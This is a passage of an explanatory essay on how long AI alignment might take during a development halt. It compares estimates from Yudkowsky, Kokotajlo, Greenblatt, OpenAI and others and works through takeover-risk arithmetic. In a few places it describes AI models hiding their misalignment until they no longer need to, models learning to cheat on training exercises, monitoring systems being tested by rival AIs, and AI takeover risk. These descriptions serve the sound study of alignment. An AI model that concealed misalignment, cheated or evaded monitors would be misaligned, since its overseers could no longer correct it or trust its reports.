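One forecaster's scores for how much agents could help with research average 6.4 for capabilities and 5.2 for safety, mainly because capabilities researchers get clearer feedback. Alignment theory scores lowest, even though it gets full marks for needing little computing power. Without that factor, its score would fall to 1.6. The forecaster therefore expects agents to help least with the theoretical work that Soares thinks may take 25 years.

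The forecaster spent about a week on the ratings and calls them very uncertain. Some readers disagreed with some of the ratings. One pointed out that when AI systems can do tasks lasting weeks, capabilities researchers may need weeks to measure whether a new system is better, while many safety experiments will still take minutes or hours.

Chen and colleagues are less hopeful about that. They expect some of the harder alignment failures to appear only when agents work for days at a time. In their experiment, each of the five agents made about thirty attempts in a row, roughly one every hour and a half. If each attempt had taken two weeks, thirty would have taken 14 months, however quickly the agents could think. They worry that alignment would still improve, but more slowly than capabilities.

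If capabilities research speeds up before alignment research, that is an argument for a halt, because the gap between what AI can do and what people can align would otherwise grow quickly. During a halt, the order matters much less, and the main factor is how much alignment research speeds up.

### What happens with more agents

Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle do months of human research in hours. That depends on how well the work divides, which Trammell has proposed a way to test. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how far each group gets in a fixed period. Keeping the period fixed helps to distinguish agents getting in each other's way from the remaining ideas becoming harder to find, since the two usually occur together.

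If a hundred agents made twice as much progress as ten, the parallelization exponent over that range would be about 0.3. If a thousand did no better than a hundred, the group would have reached its ceiling. Researchers could repeat the test with better coordination tools to see whether the ceiling rose.

A small change would make the experiment directly relevant to the value of a halt. Researchers could compare a hundred agents working for one week with ten agents working for ten weeks, which is the same amount of labour. If the smaller group made much more progress, extra agents would not be a full substitute for calendar time.

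In Anthropic's April experiments, nine agents with no assigned directions soon converged on similar ideas and did much worse than nine that each had a different starting point. This looks like the duplication that keeps the exponent below 1, and a few vague instructions removed much of it. In August, however, giving five agents different human ideas to start from made no difference. Removing the shared forum lowered one team's score on sycophancy from 23% to 17%, though each figure comes from a single run. The main experiments used nine agents in April and five in August, so they don't show what five hundred would have achieved.

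### Agents during a halt

Under the mildest kind of halt, today's agents would remain available and might become cheaper. Even at the April experiment's full cost of $22 an hour, $100 million would keep about 520 agents working around the clock for a year. That is nearly the number of technical researchers on McAleese's list, and each agent would work more than four times as many hours as a person.

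Much of this could continue under the stricter treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. Half an hour of training on one chip from the August experiment takes at most about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, several thousand times less than the 10²² FLOP at which the treaty's controls begin. But the treaty's limits on research into better algorithms would remove one of the main ways agents become cheaper.

The agents' abilities would stay roughly the same. People could still improve the software around them and let them reason for longer. In tests by Kirgis and colleagues, doing so improved the papers, but they still weren't good enough. The same group also asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to redesign the software, but the redesign didn't fix the main problems.

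For problems with a good score, agents like these might find most of what they can very early in a halt, since the August teams needed only two days for each failure. After that, progress would depend on how quickly people could design new tests worth working towards and check the results. Human judgement would then limit the later years of a halt, much as it would without the agents.

Agents with better judgement might arrive within a few years if development continued. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A halt in 2027 would keep alignment researchers from using such a system, but it would also keep anyone from using it to build a more capable one.

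## Estimates of how many years alignment needs

OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher by 2028, but nothing described so far is an estimate of how many years alignment itself would take. Several people have made such estimates. Others have proposed delays of a particular length, which readers easily confuse with estimates. Someone may propose a ten-year delay because they think alignment needs ten years, or because they doubt that governments would keep an agreement for longer.

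### Estimates of the time needed

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky replied in *Time* that six months would be far too short. He wrote that more than 60 years had passed between the first ideas about AI and the systems of 2023, and that making superhuman AI safe, only in the sense that it would not kill literally everyone, could very reasonably take at least half as long.

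Yudkowsky based his figure of 30 years or more on an analogy with 60 years of AI research, and he gave no reason for choosing half that time rather than a quarter or double. AI researchers spent much of those 60 years with computers too slow for the methods that eventually worked, and alignment researchers may not face a similar wait. On the other hand, AI researchers could learn from every program that failed, whereas Yudkowsky's main worry is that nobody would survive a failed superintelligence to learn from it. One reader of the article doubted that people would learn much in 30 years if they couldn't build the systems they were worried about.

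That July, OpenAI set itself a much shorter target when Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, announced in *Introducing Superalignment* a team that would try to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. The team's first goal was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, which it would then run on a very large scale. The team therefore had four years both to build something close to Carlsmith's alignment MVP and to use it to solve the remaining problems.

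The team lasted ten months. It introduced the weak-to-strong problem that Anthropic's agents later worked on. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and reassigned its other members. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products.

The four-year target runs until July 2027, and OpenAI never said success was certain, so it isn't a failed forecast. With less than a year to go, nobody has announced a solution. But the team lost its leaders and, by Leike's account, didn't get the computing power it needed, so we can't tell what it would have achieved in four years with stable leadership and enough computing power. Alignment research could also lack support during a halt if governments secured the extra years and then neglected the research.

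The most detailed estimate comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes scenarios about the future of AI. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from July 2026, he said that three months would be nowhere near enough and that alignment would probably take more than a year. He thought even a decade probably wouldn't be enough if humans did all the research. He was more hopeful if, during that decade, people also built human-level AI researchers that really were aligned. He thought a billion of these, working at a hundred times human speed, could plausibly finish the research in a few years.

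Kokotajlo also explained what would take so long. He expects developers to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, reassess what they have built, and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design. They can't rely on quick feedback, because a misaligned AI that understands its situation may hide its misalignment until it no longer needs to. Developers also train models on some programming exercises that can be solved only by cheating, which probably teaches the models to cheat. Companies in a race don't prioritize finding and removing all of these exercises, but they could with more time.

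Safer methods may also be less efficient, and he calls this loss of efficiency a "safety tax". For example, today's models do much of their reasoning in writing, which people can read. Suppose a new kind of model reasoned in unreadable internal signals and needed only a tenth of the computing power. A developer that kept the readable kind would need ten times as many chips to match it. If the world's supply of chips grew tenfold in two years, this would delay the developer by two years. Under a fixed limit on the size of training runs, waiting wouldn't help, and the safer model would have to be less capable.

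### Proposals for time to be bought

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, has arranged the possible delays by how much political will each would take. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five situations:

- **Plan A:** strong international cooperation allows about ten years of slow, controlled development and heavy investment in safety.
- **Plan B:** the US government secures a lead of one to three years and uses it for safety work.
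- **Plan C:** the leading company spends its lead of two to nine months on the problem.
- **Plan D:** the company has little interest, and a small internal team does what it can with limited computing power.
- **Plan E:** there is almost no dedicated effort.

He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, with the others in between. These periods are his estimates of how much time each level of political will could secure, not of how long alignment takes. He recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, although only Plan E provides less time.

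The name "Plan A" became better known through AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo are two of its six authors, according to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction, and gives something like it a 5–20% chance. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group thinks people can delay superintelligence until the world is ready, but can't prevent it altogether.

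For most of those ten years, AI systems would keep improving under supervision, until by the mid-2030s they were about as good as the best human experts in every profession. Development would then stop at that level while huge numbers of these systems worked on alignment. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that this stage would last about ten years, but a stop in the mid-2030s leaves only about five years before 2040.

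Other proposals call for longer delays. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, proposes measures to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years while countries set up international institutions to control AI. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI has no end date. It would postpone superintelligence until people could develop it safely, which might take decades.

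In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one person who had worked on it preferred a complete shutdown that would gain more than 25 years. They also liked strict limits on the supply of chips, which they thought would often gain 15 to 30 years without other measures. Another reader suggested destroying the factories and machines that make advanced chips, and guessed that rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years. These figures describe how long a policy would hold AI back, not how long researchers would need.

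In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for much less time, an extra year or two.

| Who | Kind of figure | Years | To reach what | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | time needed | 30 or more | superhuman AI that doesn't kill everyone | half the time AI itself took |
| MIRI | time needed | several generations of researchers | a way to align superintelligence | its view of how hard the problem is |
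| Kokotajlo, 2026 | time needed | probably more than 10 | alignment by human researchers alone | personal judgement |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | time needed | a few, once aligned AI researchers exist | alignment with their help | personal judgement |
| OpenAI, 2023 | a team's target | 4 | the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence | a goal that relied on automated researchers |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | time to be bought | 10, 1–3, or under 1 | safety work before AI takes over the job | what political will might secure |
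| AI Futures Project, 2026 | time to be bought | 10 | superintelligence in 2040, not 2030 | mainly how long an agreement could last |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | time to be bought | 20 | institutions that can control AI | the intended length of a ban |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | time to be bought | no fixed number | conditions for safe development | whether the conditions have been met |
| Amodei, 2026 | time to be bought | 1–2 | slower progress at the frontier | a request to companies and governments |

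### Why ten years and not thirty

Alexander says Plan A isn't longer mainly because he worries the agreement would collapse. The START treaties between the United States and Russia limited nuclear weapons for decades, but the last one expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran survived only a few years. Cheating also limits how long the plan could last. By the scenario's estimate, inspectors could account for 98.5% of the world's AI chips, and a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to become dangerous. But chips and algorithms keep improving, so training a dangerous system may eventually take so little hardware that inspectors can't find it.

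Alexander's reasons would be the same whether alignment took three years or fifty. He accepts that it could take much longer than the plan allows. He writes that waiting is much less dangerous once people have AIs they can trust to keep the peace, and that if those AIs need until 2100 to be sure about superintelligence, people should give them that time. The plan also allows the stop in the mid-2030s to continue until alignment is solved, though the agreement might not last.

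The ten-year delay is far from certain. In a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026), someone writing on the group's behalf estimated a roughly 50% chance that the agreement would dissolve or seriously weaken before 2040. If it were equally likely to fail at any point in the decade, the average delay would be about seven and a half years. Kokotajlo also warns that by the time the agreement failed, the world might have ten or a hundred times as many chips, so a renewed race would go even faster. This is why the plan requires that each country be able to destroy data centres built under the agreement.

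People who agree on how long alignment takes could still ask for very different amounts of time because they disagree about what is politically possible. One reader of Yudkowsky's article replied that if 30 years were necessary and no government would agree to it, people might as well keep building AI. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty even though they accept that the political will for it does not exist yet. Greenblatt recommends working on the plans that seem most likely to happen.

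This also means that someone can propose a ten-year plan without expecting ten years of human research to be enough. Kokotajlo, for example, estimates that a ten-year halt would probably end with alignment unsolved if it began before AI systems could do the research, so his plan has to let them improve until they can. Scher and colleagues want their halt to begin before AI systems can do the research, and they don't claim that ten years would be enough.

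### The standard, the workforce and the researchers' abilities

Estimates differ partly because they refer to different achievements. In Kokotajlo's account, developers would first build systems for monitoring AIs and strengthen those systems by having rival AIs try to defeat them. They would then use ordinary experiments to produce AIs with a strong aversion to lying and cheating. He is optimistic that this second step could succeed with "a couple years and huge investment". The resulting AIs would be good enough to help with research, but might not stay honest if someone made them much more capable. Making alignment last would take more years, and the AIs would do most of that work.

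A company with only a few months is aiming at the lower standard, an AI trustworthy enough to take over the research. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan for such a company by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, another author of the scenario. The company would keep improving its AI until it could do all further safety research, then use most of the remaining lead to make it trustworthy. Greenblatt and Larsen assume a lead of 1 to 12 months, and say that a misaligned AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome. So people who say that a few months could be useful don't necessarily think that a few months would be enough.

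Whether humans or AIs do the research makes an even bigger difference. Alexander expects AIs to do tens of billions of researcher-years of work under Plan A. Ten years of steady growth in today's field would provide about 18,000, so the AIs would do at least half a million times as much. An AI working at a hundred times human speed would finish one of the 25-year pieces in Soares's example in three months. That assumes the AIs could do such work and never had to wait for an experiment or for a person to check their results.

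Greenblatt and Larsen instead expect human understanding to become the limit, because people would have to hold the AIs back until they understood the research well enough to know it was correct. If they are right, a billion fast researchers might save far less time than you would expect from their number. The agents tested in 2026 also lacked the judgement for open-ended research, so every short estimate depends on AI that nobody has built yet. Everyone in the table who estimated how long humans would need by themselves gave a figure of at least ten years.

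Yudkowsky and Soares would instead use the time gained by a halt to make people more intelligent, and leave alignment to the researchers who result. This takes much longer than Kokotajlo's route because people grow up slowly. If parents used genetic tests in the first year of a ten-year halt to choose an embryo with unusually high expected intelligence, the child would be about nine when the halt ended. Even an exceptional researcher would probably need to be in their twenties to contribute, so a 30-year halt would leave them only a few years to work.

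Quicker methods are much less certain. A well-known 2023 proposal was to edit the genes of adults, but one of its authors wrote in the discussion of *AI 2040* that it had been far too optimistic and would need major breakthroughs. Another idea is whole brain emulation, running a detailed copy of a person's brain on a computer. The roadmap gives a guess of three to five years for this, with "very low confidence". The guess assumes that fairly powerful AIs already exist and do a huge amount of the work, and that the project could spend up to trillions of dollars. A halt that stopped people from building those AIs would also rule out this method.

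Kokotajlo doubts that higher intelligence would help as much as its supporters expect, because many people at the leading AI companies are already very intelligent and are racing to build superintelligence. His opponent in the discussion replied that if everyone's IQ were three standard deviations (45 points) lower, people would probably never have noticed that superintelligence was dangerous, so people with IQs 45 points higher might have options that we can't see.

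They were partly talking about different projects. Kokotajlo said that raising the whole population by that much would take at least about 40 years, and would probably not happen even in 60. Alignment research needs only a few hundred exceptional people. Producing them could take less time, but it would still take longer than a ten-year halt unless one of the quicker methods worked.

### What a year is worth in Greenblatt's figures

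By Greenblatt's estimates, going from Plan E, with almost no effort and no extra time, to ten years under Plan A lowers the takeover risk from 75% to 7%. That is a drop of 68 percentage points, or an average of roughly 6.8 points for each added year.

The years need not all be worth the same. If the risk fell by a constant share each year, as in Bostrom's basic model, the rate of safety progress would be about 21%:

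0.75 × (1 − 0.21)^10 ≈ 0.07

At that rate, the first year would cut the risk by about 16 points and the tenth by about two.

This calculation overstates the effect of the extra years. Under Plan E, hardly anyone is working on safety, so adding ten years to it would change little. Plan A adds heavy investment, slower development and cooperation between governments, and some of those would reduce the risk even without much delay. If half the improvement came from these other changes, an added year would be worth 3.4 points on average. Greenblatt's figures aren't enough to work out the actual split. Comparing Plan A with Plan B would come closer to measuring the effect of time, but those plans also differ in how far governments cooperate and how slowly AI improves.

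Kokotajlo's figures imply a smaller benefit. He thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the race continues, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if something like Plan A happens. If the risk starts at 50%, it falls by 35 percentage points in ten years. That is an average of 3.5 points a year, or about 11% of the remaining risk each year if the rate is constant. The starting risk could be higher, since "more likely than not" could mean any probability above 50%, and "total catastrophe" may cover more than an AI takeover.

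Entering either pair of figures in Bostrom's formula gives a best wait of about nine years. This supports a ten-year plan if time causes the whole improvement, as both calculations assume. If time caused only half of the fall in Greenblatt's risk, taking it from 75% to 41% in ten years, the risk would fall by about 6% a year. The best wait would then be about 15 years, and the average person would gain by waiting longer than Plan A does.

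### What surveys have asked

Surveys cover far more people than the handful who have published estimates, but they have mostly not asked how many years alignment needs. In 2024 AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, asked more than 100 alignment researchers whether they agreed that current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI. Most did not agree. The respondents were volunteers, so they may not represent the field.

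The answers depend on both when people expect AGI and how long they think alignment will take. Suppose one researcher expects AGI in five years and alignment in twelve, while another expects AGI in thirty years and alignment in a hundred. Both would say the field is not on track. A ten-year halt would be enough for the first researcher, since alignment would be finished three years before AGI arrived. By the second researcher's estimate, alignment would still come 60 years after AGI.

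Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, has asked whether people will solve the "control problem" before anyone creates a weak form of AGI. A forecaster might give this a low probability only because they expect AGI soon. The result also depends on how the question defines a solution, which is what alignment researchers disagree about most.

In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. In one set of questions, it described the alignment problem and asked how hard it was compared with other problems in AI. More than half said it was harder or much harder. This sample is much larger and less dominated by people who already worry about alignment. But most of the respondents didn't work on the problem, and we can't convert "harder" into years without knowing which problems they compared it with.

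None of these questions calls for an answer in years. In a useful survey, respondents could consider a particular halt, with today's models and a fixed number of researchers, and estimate when there would be a 50% chance of a solution that most of those researchers accepted. They could then estimate how that chance would change if either the time or the staff doubled. The answers would still be guesses, but they would show whether researchers think time or people matter more.

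### How much weight the estimates deserve

The published figures come from very few people, many of whom work together, so the table's ten rows represent perhaps four or five independent groups. Yudkowsky, Soares, and Scher and colleagues are all at MIRI. Greenblatt helped write *AI 2040* with Kokotajlo, so their similar ten-year plans are not independent estimates. Leike, who led OpenAI's four-year effort, now works for Amodei at Anthropic.

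The published estimates also leave out the people most likely to expect a short wait. Kokotajlo describes a wide range of opinion, including researchers who think there is no serious problem and others who think companies can solve it as they go without slowing down much. Both groups would put the extra time needed at or near zero, but they have little reason to publish an estimate. Published estimates are therefore probably longer, on average, than the ones researchers would give in private.

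The longest estimates come from MIRI, which campaigns for a halt, and some of the shortest come from companies that would lose money if one happened. Both groups may adjust their numbers to suit what they want, or people may choose where to work according to how hard they think alignment is. Either way, a reader can predict much of the disagreement from the organisations involved, which would be harder if the numbers followed closely from shared evidence.

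Some of these forecasters have good records on other questions. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt came second among 413 entries in a 2025 competition to forecast AI progress, and Kokotajlo's earlier predictions about AI have also held up well. But those predictions were about what AI would be able to do, and people could check them within a few years. Nobody has a record of predicting how long it takes to align a superintelligence, because nobody has aligned one yet. Skill at forecasting AI's abilities may help in judging when automated researchers will arrive, but it is much less useful for judging how long they would then need.

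Forecasters could start building a relevant track record with smaller predictions. One candidate is Kokotajlo's estimate that it would take a couple of years to make AIs with a strong aversion to lying, if he and his critics could agree beforehand on a test that the AIs couldn't recognise as one. If that estimate turned out to be badly wrong, it would be a good reason to distrust his estimates for the harder steps, though being right would not confirm his estimate for superintelligence.
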